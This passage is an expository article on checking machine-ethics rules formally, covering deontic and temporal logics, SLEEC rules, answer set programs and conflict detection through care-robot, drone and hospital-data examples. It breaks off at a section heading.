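# Checking machine-ethics rules automatically in multi-agent systems

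## Machine ethics, agents and the idea of a formal check

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies ethical reasoning by computers and robots. Part of the field treats ethics as an engineering requirement. People write down what a machine must and must not do in a language precise enough for a program to read, and another program, called a checker, tests whether the machine complies. An agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions.

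*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype home-care robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook a simple pasta dish. Under one of its rules, when the robot detects a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call during those four minutes. The "unless" part is an exception clause, which some of the literature calls a defeater. Suppose the engineers mistakenly design the robot to finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. A checker searches a model of this design and returns a sequence of events that breaks the rule. The robot announces the meal, starts to fetch ingredients and detects a fall. Three minutes pass before it abandons the ingredients,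 and two more before the person assents and it places the call, one minute too late. The engineers can use this sequence to find the fault in the design before a real fall happens.

This works only because the rule is limited to things the robot can detect, such as a person on the floor or a spoken yes, and things it can do, such as place a call. Somebody also had to decide that asking for assent is a fair stand-in for respecting a person's autonomy. The check relies on all of this and can't show whether four minutes is the right limit.

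### Which machines have ethics that can be inspected

The philosopher James Moor sorted ethical machines into four kinds. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether intended or not. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Moor, 2009) includes even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples are cash machines that pay out the right amount and aircraft systems that warn pilots of a collision. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information about varied situations and works out what to do, even when principles conflict. A full ethical agent does this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

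Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, define the highest category of agent differently. For them, a full moral agent is one that can decide its own criteria of right and wrong, and they report that most experts think no existing computer system does so to any meaningful extent. If an explicit agent does not choose its own standards, whoever builds or deploys it remains responsible for its reasoning and needs a way to verify that reasoning. Developers could avoid this need by building only implicit agents, but when a machine must work in changing and uncertain surroundings, they find it hard to decide in advance what the ethical action will be in every situation.

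Explicit agents suit a checker because their ethical principles are typically stored as data, so it can read them, vary them and trace which of them decided a case. A cash machine's honesty, by contrast, is spread through its code and hardware. Engineers can test that it pays the right sum, but it contains no separate principle for them to examine. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, and that one agent may be of several kinds. For example, the care robot looks implicit if its engineers work the fall rule into the control program and discard the text. It looks much more explicit if they keep the rule as a separate guardrail that constrains the robot's decisions as it runs. A checker can test the behaviour of either version, but it can inspect a stored rule only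 in the second.

Top-down machine ethics programs in an ethical theory or a list of principles, while bottom-up machine ethics has the system learn from data to tell right from wrong. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a bottom-up program that received pairs of actions from particular dilemmas, with the more ethical action in each pair marked, and inferred a general rule for which action to prefer. A hybrid system may, for example, learn how good or bad various outcomes are and then apply a fixed theory to them.

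Top-down systems are generally easier to verify because their designers choose the theory before the machine goes into use and it does not change afterwards, so a check made beforehand still applies. But Charisi and colleagues also point out that engineers can implement a general guideline only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation, and that the approach works best in limited domains with predictable contexts. Learned systems usually scale better, according to Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report on robots and other autonomous machines. Learned systems, including language models, are also harder to verify. Training can strongly discourage a behaviour and still leave some probability that it occurs, as Drechsler and Plump (2026) observe in *Formal Raising*. They propose that a separate rule engine compare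 the candidate actions before the agent takes one. A system that learns its rules but stores them as explicit statements can again be checked with the older verification techniques.

### Beliefs, desires, intentions and other agents

Researchers who want to verify an agent often build it on the belief-desire-intention model. The agent stores beliefs (what it currently treats as true of its surroundings), desires (the outcomes it is meant to bring about) and intentions (the goals it has committed to, with plans for reaching them). It updates its beliefs from its sensors, chooses a goal, selects a plan and carries out the next step.

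Words like "belief" and "goal" need not imply that a program has an inner life. Moor borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a complicated system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, as when people say a word processor "believes" a word is misspelt. In a belief-desire-intention program, beliefs are entries in a data structure, which helps a checker because a specification can refer to them. Engineers can require that the care robot place its call whenever it *believes* that someone has fallen. If the robot meets that requirement and still fails to call for a fallen person, the fault probably lies in its perception, not its reasoning.

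A multi-agent system consists of several agents, sometimes including people, whose actions affect one another. Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, regards ethics as inherently multi-agent because it involves one's concern for another. On that view, one robot with one patient is already a multi-agent case. With more artificial agents, rules that are adequate for each agent may fail for the group. For example, two care robots in one house might each be excused from calling for help when the other is nearer to a fallen person. If each wrongly believes the other is nearer, both follow the rule according to their beliefs, and neither calls. Adding agents also makes checking more work, because the number of joint states multiplies. Two agents with ten possible states each have a hundred joint states, and six such agents have a million.

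The usual remedy is a norm, a constraint on behaviour that regulates how agents treat one another. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, reasons that if the norms are ethical both individually and collectively, one can expect agents that follow them to behave ethically. That condition is demanding, and Nallur adds that nobody has settled which norm should prevail when agents differ, and that getting several autonomous agents to agree on even a single norm has proved hard.

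### What a check consists of

A formal specification is a requirement written in a language with exact meaning, so that a program can test whether it holds. These languages typically have operators for obligation and time. Many specifications take what Farrell and colleagues call the assumption/guarantee form, in which the system guarantees some properties on the assumption that others hold. In this form, the fall rule guarantees a timely call, assuming that the fall detector works.

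A scenario describes a situation's agents, facts, available actions and their consequences. Dennis and Fisher use one in which an uncrewed aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Its options may include an empty field, an empty public road, a field with overhead power lines and a field with people in it. The checker gives an action a verdict of permitted, forbidden, preferred or undecided.

Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether the specification is the right one. Dennis and Fisher have worked on both. They verified a robot "governor", a component that ranks proposed tasks by Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics (do not harm humans or let them come to harm, obey orders, protect yourself, in that order of precedence). They checked every way in which two or three tasks could compare under the laws. For instance, the governor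 chose a task that broke the third law only when every alternative broke the first or the second. This established that the program applied Asimov's laws correctly. They acknowledge that it did not establish whether the people concerned would want those preferences.

The aircraft test comes closer to validation. Dennis and Fisher ranked harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. They also worked out for themselves what the aircraft ought to do, and checked that it would land on the road only if no empty field was available. Because they did not simply take the expected answer from the program, a mismatch could have exposed a bad rule as well as a bad implementation.

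The care robot's fall rule shows why rules need validation as well as verification. The rule requires the person's assent, which an unconscious person cannot give, so a robot that followed it exactly would leave that person without help and still pass verification. Calinescu and colleagues found the fault by testing the rules against the robot's safety purpose. Dennis and Fisher argue that approval from the people concerned does not guarantee that someone will notice such a fault.

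### Methods of checking

Model checking automatically searches every possible run of a model for one that breaks a stated property. It tests whether the property φ holds in the model *M*, written *M* ⊨ φ. If φ does not hold, the checker can return a run that breaks it, as it did for the care robot.

Theorem proving uses a derivation instead of a search. Engineers describe the system with a logical formula ψ and prove ⊢ ψ ⇒ φ, which means that the property φ follows from the description. One proof can cover infinitely many cases, but finding it often takes expert guidance.

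Answer set programming is a kind of logic programming. A programmer writes facts and rules, and a solver computes the sets of conclusions, called answer sets, that the rules support. It suits rules with exceptions, because a conclusion can hold by default and be withdrawn when an exception applies. *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind, in which a robot opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed. If the undressed user is also distressed, the robot opens them anyway, with a warning.

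A runtime monitor watches an agent while it acts and can issue a warning, block an action or substitute another. It helps when no adequate model exists beforehand, but it checks only the run in progress. Farrell and colleagues describe one that checked the distance between a ceiling-mounted robot and a human operator in a simulated warehouse.

### The ethics as an input

All these methods need someone to supply the ethics. Consequentialist theories judge an action by its outcomes. Duty-based (deontological) theories classify actions as required, forbidden or permitted, as *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics* (2026) also describes them. Virtue ethics starts from character and bases its guidance on how a person with admirable traits would act. Charisi and colleagues find character-based theories less useful for machines because these theories do not specifically address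 individual actions. A checker would probably have nothing to test until someone defined the virtue in terms of observable conduct.

Nallur's survey found no consensus on which theory suits which domain. Drechsler and Plump leave the choice to the user of their rule engine, who declares an ethical model as a list of properties, each with a priority and a mark showing whether it is strict. Two institutions can run the same engine on different lists and get different verdicts, and nothing in the engine shows that either list is correct.

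### From a principle to a decision

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) distinguish principles, rules and actions in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*. Dignity, for example, is a principle whose legal side in adult care includes privacy. An action that conforms to the principle is keeping a user's sensitive information confidential unless the user permits disclosure.

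The fall rule developed in a similar way but went through more steps. It began with the principle of respect for autonomy. Stakeholders chose assent as an observable proxy, tied it to the robot's voice recognition and wrote the rule. Engineers then modelled the robot, and the checker compared the model with the rule and returned a result. People then decide whether to change the design, change the rule or cancel the robot. Calinescu and colleagues count cancellation as a positive outcome when the alternative is a machine that violates norms. People may also have to step in while an agent is running. When two actions violate exactly the same properties, Drechsler and Plump's engine reports a tie, and a higher layer of the system can pass the choice to a person, which is called escalation.

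Something can go wrong at every stage of this path. A person may assent out of confusion, and a model leaves out most of the house. Abstraction, the step that reduces a real situation to symbols, deserves particular suspicion. Drechsler and Plump's engine can work with the statement that an action manipulates someone, but it cannot establish that the statement is true of a given conversation. If the label is wrong, a formally correct decision may still be bad. A proof therefore holds only relative to the specification and the model of the world behind it.

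Methods of checking can be compared by their efficiency, consistency and reusability. Efficiency concerns the computing time a method needs and the hours people spend on rules, models and review. Consistency covers whether an agent can obey all its rules together and whether like cases receive like verdicts. According to Nallur, the developers of an early rule-based governor ran into problems of speed, and even simple contradictions in rules and situations made it difficult to guarantee the governor's behaviour. Reusability is the share of the rules, models and proofs that can be kept in a new setting. Drechsler and Plump improve it by keeping the engine separate from the rules, so that a new rule does not require a new engine. Proofs are harder to reuse because, as Farrell and colleagues warn, operating a system outside its original assumptions can invalidate earlier verification results.

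## Writing ethical rules in a formal language

A hospital might want its software agents to follow the rule that an agent must not pass a patient's data to another agent without consent. People mostly understand this rule as written, but a checker cannot use it until someone specifies whether consent covers one recipient or every recipient, whether a patient can withdraw it, and what an agent should do after breaking the rule.

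The first step is to split the sentence into predicates, which are statements with gaps for names. Let Pass(x, y, z) mean that x passes z's data to y, and let Consent(z, y) mean that z currently consents to y having the data. The variables x and y range over agents and z ranges over patients, so one formula beginning "for all x, y and z" (written ∀x ∀y ∀z) covers every agent and patient in the building. Roles are also predicates, so the hospital can use Nurse(y) to exempt nurses without listing them by name.

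A rule can also refer to what an agent believes, as in the care robot's case. Here Bₓ φ means "agent x believes φ" and ¬ means "not". The hospital could forbid the transfer either when ¬Consent(z, y) holds or when ¬Bₓ Consent(z, y) holds. An agent that makes the transfer because it believes a forged consent form breaks the first rule but not the second. A variable can also range over beliefs if the language treats each stored belief as an object. The hospital can then protect what an agent has inferred about a patient, as well as the files it received.

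### Obligation, permission and time

Deontic logic is the logic of duties. O φ means that φ is obligatory, P φ that it is permitted and F φ that it is forbidden. One operator is enough to define the other two:

- F φ = O ¬φ
- P φ = ¬O ¬φ

A transfer is forbidden when it is obligatory not to make it, and permitted when there is no such obligation. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) applies the operators for obligation, prohibition and permission to the data-collection rules of a study that uses people's financial records. Its requirements came from an institutional ethics review and a data protection assessment.

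The best-known system, standard deontic logic, defines O using possible worlds. Each situation has a set of ideal alternatives, in which everyone does what they ought to do. O φ holds if φ is true in all of them, and P φ holds if φ is true in at least one. Two of its principles cause problems later. The first is that there is always at least one ideal alternative, so O φ and O ¬φ cannot both hold. The second is that if ψ follows logically from φ, then O ψ follows from O φ.

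Under these definitions, anything not forbidden is permitted, which may be too lax for medical records. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit permission from a lack of evidence for a prohibition. With that distinction, a hospital can refuse any transfer that no rule mentions.

Temporal operators specify when a duty must be fulfilled. □φ means that φ is true now and always will be, ◇φ that it is true now or will be eventually, and Xφ that it is true at the next step. If one step lasts a minute, "φ within two minutes" is φ ∨ Xφ ∨ XXφ, where ∨ means "or". A small error in a formula can change the duty. Drechsler and Plump sketch an emergency rule in the style of the Property Specification Language, a standard notation for checking hardware designs, and write next_a[1..2](assistance) to require assistance in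 a window of two steps. In the standard language, next_a requires the condition at every step of the window, while next_e requires it at least once.

The "until" operator can also add an unintended requirement. The formula φ U ψ means that φ stays true until ψ becomes true, and in the usual definition ψ must eventually become true. If the hospital wrote ¬Pass U Consent, it would therefore require every patient to consent eventually. Drechsler and Plump avoid operators of this kind for authorisation. They store a statement, "authorised", that becomes true only after valid human authorisation, and require it to be true whenever the protected action occurs. For medical data, the system would also have to reset the statement when a patient withdraws consent.

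Soldà and colleagues distinguish two kinds of duty with a deadline. A maintenance obligation requires the agent to keep something true up to the deadline, such as keeping a file sealed for an hour, and the agent can break it again every minute. An achievement obligation requires the agent to do something at least once before the deadline, such as calling for help within four minutes, and the agent can fail only when the time runs out. They advise against writing a deadline simply as O applied to a temporal formula, because an obligation to pay by January would then entail an obligation to pay by every later date, and one late payment could count as many violations.

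The operators above describe a single run of events. Branching-time logics can also express that something happens in some possible future, or in all of them. Ghosh and Smith, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, build a model from obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions and query it in branching-time logic. For the hospital, a useful query would be whether any possible future contains a transfer without consent.

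### The same rule in three notations

As a deontic and temporal formula, the consent rule looks like this, with ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then":

□ ∀x ∀y ∀z ((x ≠ y ∧ ¬Consent(z, y)) → F Pass(x, y, z))

The formula specifies who sends the data, who receives it and whose data it is. Because □ applies the formula at every moment, a patient who withdraws consent at noon is protected from noon onwards. The formula can still be true during a breach, when F Pass(x, y, z) and Pass(x, y, z) are both true. An ordinary engineering requirement, "no transfer without consent ever happens", would be false of a system that leaked data and would give no basis for duties after the leak.

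The formula provides no way to settle a conflict with another duty, such as getting help to an unconscious patient. Drechsler and Plump consider temporal logic alone insufficient for this reason. Their sample privacy property is just "never disclose private information", and they allow for exceptions by ranking properties instead of writing the exceptions into them.

The SLEEC language, named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules, is closer to English. Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023), in *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements*, give its full grammar. A writer first declares events, which happen at an instant, and measures, which are values that the agent can read at any time. A rule then has a trigger, a response and optional exception clauses:

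```
ShareRule when DataRequested
          then not PassData within 60 minutes
          unless patientConsents
```

"Within" sets a time limit. An "otherwise" clause gives a fallback if a required response does not happen in time, and ShareRule does not need one. The grammar requires a time limit for every prohibition, so that no rule can disable an action permanently.

Yaman and colleagues define the meaning of each rule by translating it into a process, a small formal program that interacts with others and counts time in ticks. The process waits for the trigger, immediately reads the measures, enforces the response and goes back to waiting. For ShareRule, this has consequences that are not clear from the English wording. If the patient consents five minutes after the request, the block stays in place for the remaining 55 minutes. Once the hour is over, the agent may pass the data without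 consent, as long as no new request has arrived.

SLEEC events also have no parameters for names. PassData does not identify a patient or a recipient, so a ward with 20 patients and three possible recipients would need 60 separate transfer events to distinguish them. This simplicity lets the people who know the ward read the rule. Calinescu and colleagues report that technical and non-technical stakeholders worked on the language together.

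An answer set program brings the names back:

```
forbidden(pass(X,Y,Z)) :- agent(X), agent(Y), patient(Z),
                          X != Y, not consent(Z,Y).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and "not" means that there is no evidence for what follows. With no consent on record, the solver derives that the transfer is forbidden. If a clerk adds consent(ana, clinic), the solver drops the prohibition on passing Ana's data to the clinic and keeps the others. This default favours privacy, which seems right here, although the program does not distinguish a patient who refused from one whom nobody asked.

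The program describes a single moment. To cover an hour, the programmer must add a time to each statement. The solver normally makes a copy of the rule for every combination of values its variables can take, so five agents and 20 patients give 400 copies, or 24,000 if the hour is divided into minutes. "Forbidden" is also only a label, so the program can derive that the same transfer is both forbidden and obligatory unless the programmer rules that out.

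### What "unless" means

Much of the ethical content of such rules is in their exception clauses, so the exact meaning of these clauses matters. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) defines "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ, which leaves open what happens when ψ is true. For example, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" seems to imply that she stays away if she is in Rome. This implication is not part of the meaning, because a speaker can add "and if she is in Rome, she may still attend remotely" without contradiction.

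The phrase "in which case" fills that gap. "φ unless ψ, in which case χ" means (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ). Troquard and colleagues apply this to a version of the curtains rule in which the robot explains any refusal, and get three plain conditionals:

- asked ∧ dressed → open
- asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → keep closed ∧ explain
- asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → open

When a rule has two or more exception clauses, its meaning depends on how they nest, and the published definitions disagree. Yaman and colleagues give a rule for a firefighting drone: when the camera starts, the drone must sound an alarm, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home, unless the temperature is above 35 °C, in which case nothing is required. Suppose it is 40 °C and nobody is nearby. In their definition, the last exception whose condition is true takes precedence, so the drone has no duty. In the main translation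 by Troquard and colleagues, the temperature clause counts only when the person clause already applies, so the drone must sound the alarm. Troquard and colleagues mention the other bracketing as an alternative. The two readings agree on the curtains rule, so testing only that example would not reveal the difference.

### Duties that arise from a violation

An exception clause covers cases in which a rule does not apply, but ethics also needs rules for what to do when someone breaks a rule that does. These are called contrary-to-duty obligations, and the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described in 1963 how badly deontic logic handles them. In the "gentle murderer" example, an agent must not kill, but if it does kill, it must kill gently. Let k stand for "the agent kills" and g for "the agent kills gently", and suppose that the agent does kill.

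1. O ¬k: the agent must not kill.
2. k → O g: if it kills, it must kill gently.
3. k: it kills.
4. O g, from lines 2 and 3.
5. O g → O k, because killing gently logically implies killing.
6. O k, from lines 4 and 5.
7. O k → ¬O ¬k, because standard deontic logic rules out conflicting duties.
8. ¬O ¬k, from lines 6 and 7, which contradicts line 1.

In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so a checker that uses these rules could now derive any duty. The premises are all ordinary. A careful hospital might add to its consent rule that an agent that passes data without consent must at least encrypt it. Passing encrypted data is still passing data, so the same steps lead to an obligation to leak it.

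Moving the operator so that line 2 becomes O(k → g), a duty to make the whole conditional true, removes the contradiction because line 4 no longer follows. But the revised rule gives the murderer no guidance. ¬k logically implies "if k, then anything at all", so O ¬k already yields O(k → g), and it equally yields a duty to kill cruelly if one kills.

The step from O g to O k relies on the principle that if something is obligatory, so is whatever follows from it. The same principle produces Ross's paradox, in which a duty to post a letter entails a duty to post it or burn it. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) treats such puzzles as sanity checks for any formal language of norms.

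### Ways to repair the logic

One repair makes the condition part of the operator. O(g/k) means that g is obligatory given k, and its usual interpretation considers only the best situations in which k is true. The general prohibition on killing concerns the best situations overall, so the two duties do not conflict. Line 4 fails because O(g/k) and k do not by themselves imply O g. But a robot has to act, so it eventually needs some principle that turns a conditional duty into an actual one. Logicians have built many logics around this choice. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework in which users can run and combine a range of logics that withstand these paradoxes.

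Soldà and colleagues instead weaken the ban on conflicting duties by allowing a duty to do something and a prohibition on doing it to hold together, provided that the agent has violated one of them. When a killing occurs at the second moment of a run, their system returns a model in which killing is forbidden throughout, and both killing and killing gently are obligatory at that moment. The contradiction no longer spreads to unrelated duties, but the output still includes the obligation to kill and would misguide a planner that took it literally.

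Defeasible rules hold by default but give way to stronger evidence. In defeasible deontic logic, the rule "birds usually fly" supports the conclusion that a particular bird flies, but a rule that applies if the bird is a penguin can block that conclusion. Such a blocking rule is called a defeater. In the SLEEC literature, the term is broader and covers exception clauses that may also replace the original duty with a new one.

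Defeasible rules suit exceptions well, but a contrary-to-duty obligation should not be treated as an exception. Hatschka and colleagues explain the difference with a set of rules for holiday cottages. There must be no fence. If there is a fence, it must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, a fence is allowed. A fence by the sea therefore breaks no rule, while a white fence inland is still a violation, though a less serious one. Similarly, consent makes a data transfer permissible, while encryption only makes a transfer without consent a less serious breach. If a programmer writes "no transfer without consent, unless encrypted", the agent may share anything it encrypts.

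The repair by Hatschka and colleagues uses weak constraints, which are conditions that an answer set may violate at a price. The solver then looks for the answer sets with the lowest penalty. Following their patterns, the two hospital rules for a single transfer become:

```
:~ -forbidden(pass), not consent. [1:2]
:~ do(pass), not consent, -obligatory(encrypt). [1:2]
```

The minus sign means "it is false that". In the brackets, the first number is the size of the penalty and the second is its level. The solver minimises penalties at higher levels first. A shared set of rules lets the solver consider each action as obligatory or not, forbidden or not, and done or not. These rules exclude combinations in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent does something forbidden.

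If the agent has not yet acted and there is no consent, the answer with the lowest penalty is that the transfer is forbidden and does not happen. If the transfer is a fact, the solver cannot also list it as forbidden. It incurs one penalty at level 2 and avoids another by making encryption obligatory, so the agent gets useful guidance and no contradiction arises. The drawback is that the breach appears only as a penalty, so anyone who reads the list of duties without the penalties would not learn that the transfer was wrong.

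Hatschka and colleagues also acknowledge that even simple rules for a Pac-Man player needed many constraints, and that duties to maintain a condition are awkward to express. An agent told to "see to it that the child stays dry" must avoid wetting the child and may also have to keep the child indoors before it rains. They suggest using answer set programs with temporal operators for such duties.

### A deontic temporal logic applied to real decisions

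In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya and Rao (2025) combine the deontic and temporal operators with quantifiers to state what fairness and explainability require. Stable fairness, for instance, is written □Fair(x), which means that system x is fair now and at every later time. They write five properties for each of two systems and test them on example datasets with Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once. One system is COMPAS, which courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and the other predicts whether a loan application should succeed.

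COMPAS satisfied two properties, on assessing people with prior offences and on appeals, and failed the three on sensitive attributes and labels given to people without prior offences. The loan system satisfied three properties and failed those on equal treatment of similar applicants and on sensitive attributes. Priya and Rao conclude that neither system is ethical by their criteria. They checked recorded decisions, not the models' internal workings, and make no claim about the systems in actual use.

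For COMPAS, Priya and Rao express the ban on labelling people by sensitive attributes as ¬P(η → σ), where η means that the system considers a person's sensitive attributes and σ that it labels the person a likely reoffender. By the definitions above, this formula is equivalent to O(η ∧ ¬σ), which requires the system to consider everyone's sensitive attributes and label nobody a likely reoffender. The intended rule was presumably F(η ∧ σ). The loan property on sensitive attributes has the same form, so it requires the system to consider those attributes and refuse every loan.

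Other results depend on how Priya and Rao tied the predicates to columns of data. "The system considers sensitive attributes" is true of a COMPAS record whenever the person is African-American, whether or not the system used that fact. "The system performs an assessment" is true whenever the reoffending column contains a 1. In the data, the property that assessments must not use sensitive attributes therefore becomes "everyone who is not African-American reoffended". A single person of another race who did not reoffend makes it fail, and that has no bearing on discrimination.

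Some of the successful checks are just as uninformative. The loan system has a duty to reach a decision on every application, which Priya and Rao write as O(δ ∨ ¬δ), where δ means approval. Every application is either approved or not approved, so no system could fail this check. The right to appeal against a refusal also passes, because they define "may appeal" as true of exactly the applications that the system refused.

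The general axioms need similar scrutiny. Under one, any system with an added explanation tool is ethical, and under another, every ethical system is always fair. Together they imply that adding an explanation tool to a biased system makes it permanently fair, though Priya and Rao do not draw this conclusion. Readers can find these faults because Priya and Rao published their formulas and column definitions, and it would have been much harder with only a fairness score.

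### Expressive power and the cost of checking

Rules written in a more expressive language usually take more work to check. The table gives worst-case results for deciding what follows from a set of rules, or whether the rules can all be true together.

| Language | What it can express | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| SLEEC rules in propositional logic, with only negated conditions and positive duties (Troquard and colleagues) | A narrow class of duties at one moment | Polynomial time |
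| SLEEC rules in propositional logic (Troquard and colleagues) | Duties and exceptions at one moment | coNP-complete |
| Linear temporal logic (Priya and Rao) | Sequences of events | PSPACE-complete |
| Deontic temporal equilibrium logic (Soldà and colleagues) | Duties, defaults and violations over time | EXPSPACE-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows at a manageable rate as the rules get longer. No known method guarantees this for coNP-complete problems. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard, but the memory they need grows at a polynomial rate. For EXPSPACE-complete problems, the memory can grow exponentially. Priya and Rao did not measure running times, but they note that mixing deontic and temporal operators can raise the difficulty from PSPACE to EXPTIME-hard, where the time can grow exponentially.

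These are worst cases, and the rules people actually write may be far easier. Soldà and colleagues identify a restricted part of their logic that is only PSPACE-complete and still covers all their examples, including fines for breaking quarantine and duties that lapse when a lockdown ends. But it deals with only a single agent, and they leave multi-agent systems to future work.

Variables add a difficulty that the table does not show. If formulas may quantify over an unlimited domain, no program can decide for every formula whether it is valid. Checkers usually avoid this by fixing a finite list of agents and patients and copying the rule for each combination, as in the 24,000 copies for one hour on a small ward. But when a new agent joins the ward, the checker has to generate the copies that mention it, and a result from the old list does not cover them.

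## Checking a set of rules for conflicts and gaps

Rules that make sense one at a time can leave an agent with no permitted action when two of them apply at once. For example, a lawyer may write a rule that protects a person's right to refuse help, and a safety engineer may write another that requires getting help quickly in a fire. The two rules clash if the smoke alarm goes off just after someone has fallen and refused help. A program can look for such clashes before anyone builds the agent, because it needs only the rules.

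### Where the rules come from

The care robot's rules come from a process that Calinescu and colleagues divide into five stages. Developers first list what the agent can perceive and do. Ethicists, lawyers, regulators, developers and users then derive rules from principles, and a program checks the rules against one another. Engineers next build the rules into the agent and, finally, verify that it obeys them. If a problem arises at any stage, the group can return to an earlier one.

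The robot comes from a project called ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction). The project chose its two tasks, help with cooking and emergency calls, together with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Ethical principles then added to the list of capabilities. Beneficence and autonomy suggested that the robot should notice when the user is busy and be able to postpone a reminder, and published AI guidelines suggested that it should check whether a fallen person assents to a call. Three of the resulting rules, in plain English, are:

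- R1: Once a meal is due, the robot has 10 minutes to tell the user. If the user is busy, it postpones the reminder.
- R2: Once the smoke alarm sounds, the robot has two minutes to call emergency support.
- R3: This is the fall rule, which requires a call within four minutes of a fall, or bars one for those four minutes if the person does not assent.

### Four faults

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define a rule set's faults in terms of the runs it allows. Let L(R) be the set of runs that obey every rule in a rule set R.

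A *conflict* exists when triggering a rule makes a violation unavoidable. If this happens every time the rule is triggered, no run in L(R) triggers it, and the conflict is vacuous. If it happens only after certain histories, the conflict is situational. In that case, the agent has broken no rule before the trigger, but every possible continuation breaks at least one.

A rule r is *redundant* if removing it allows no new runs, so that L(R without r) = L(R). For example, a dressing robot might have to signal immediately when a dressed user asks it to open the curtains, and open them within 20 minutes of signalling. A third rule, to open them within 30 minutes of the request, would be redundant because the first two already require the robot to open them within 20 minutes. It would no longer be redundant if the 20-minute limit were raised to 40.

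A rule set R is *insufficient* if it permits some behaviour c that stakeholders want to prevent, so that L(R) ∩ L(c) is not empty. For instance, R3 bars a call against the person's wishes for only four minutes. If the stakeholders also object to such a call in the fifth minute, the three ALMI rules are insufficient.

A rule set R is *over-restrictive* if it rules out some behaviour p that the agent is there to provide, so that L(R) ∩ L(p) is empty. In Feng and colleagues' example, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It can't stay with a fallen user for half an hour, because it must leave within 25 minutes of the fall.

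A checker can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone. For the other two faults, people have to list the behaviours they fear and the ones they need, so the checker will miss any gap that nobody thought of.

### Checking rules in pairs

Yaman and colleagues translate each rule into a small timed process and check the rules two at a time. They run the two processes in parallel, so that any event they share must happen in both at once. FDR, a model checker for such processes, then searches for two kinds of dead end. In a deadlock, no event can happen and time cannot pass, typically because one rule's deadline has arrived while the other still bars the required event. In a timed deadlock, time can pass but no event can ever happen. The SLEEC-TK toolkit automates these steps.

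Two of the firefighting drone's rules deadlock. One requires it to go home within a minute if its battery is critical and the air is below 25 °C. The other forbids it from going home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm. FDR returned a run in which the battery becomes critical at 20 °C and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. After another 47 seconds, the minute is up, and the first rule requires the drone to go home while the second still forbids it.

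Rules that share no events cannot interfere with each other, so the method skips those pairs. The full ALMI set of 39 rules has only 741 pairs, even before any are skipped. Yaman and colleagues expect that most agents will have tens of rules at most and that pairwise checks will stay feasible at that size.

The method misses faults that involve more than two rules. In the curtains example, the first two rules make the third redundant only in combination, so no pairwise check would report the redundancy. The conflict check also holds each measure at a single value for the whole run, so it misses conflicts that arise when somebody changes their mind. For example, a rule that applies only when a person assents never applies in the same run as one that applies only when the person refuses. Numeric measures need a finite range, and with the range of 0 to 35 that Yaman and colleagues mention, FDR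 would never test an exception for temperatures above 35 °C.

### Checking the whole set

Feng and colleagues translate all the rules together into first-order logic, treating each occurrence of an event as an object with a time. The 30-minute curtains rule then states that for every request q from a dressed user there is an opening o with

time(q) ≤ time(o) ≤ time(q) + 30.

Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, adds one statement to the translated rules and asks a solver whether everything can be true together.

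| Fault | Statement added to the rules | Answer that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Something triggers rule r | Impossible |
| Redundancy | Something breaks rule r (after removing r from the set) | Impossible |
| Over-restrictiveness | The desired behaviour happens | Impossible |
| Insufficiency | The feared behaviour happens | Possible |

When the solver finds that a behaviour is impossible, it produces a proof, and the tool highlights the clauses and deadlines used in that proof. When a feared behaviour is possible, the tool shows a run in which it happens.

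Situational conflicts do not fit this scheme, because finding one means showing that some history exists for which *every* continuation breaks a rule. The tool instead looks for a history in which a rule triggers while other duties already block the response it requires. Every conflict it finds this way is real, but it does not cover what Feng and colleagues call transitive situational conflicts, in which nothing blocks the response itself. A likely example is a response that the agent can carry out but that triggers another duty it cannot fulfil.

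### A fall followed by a fire

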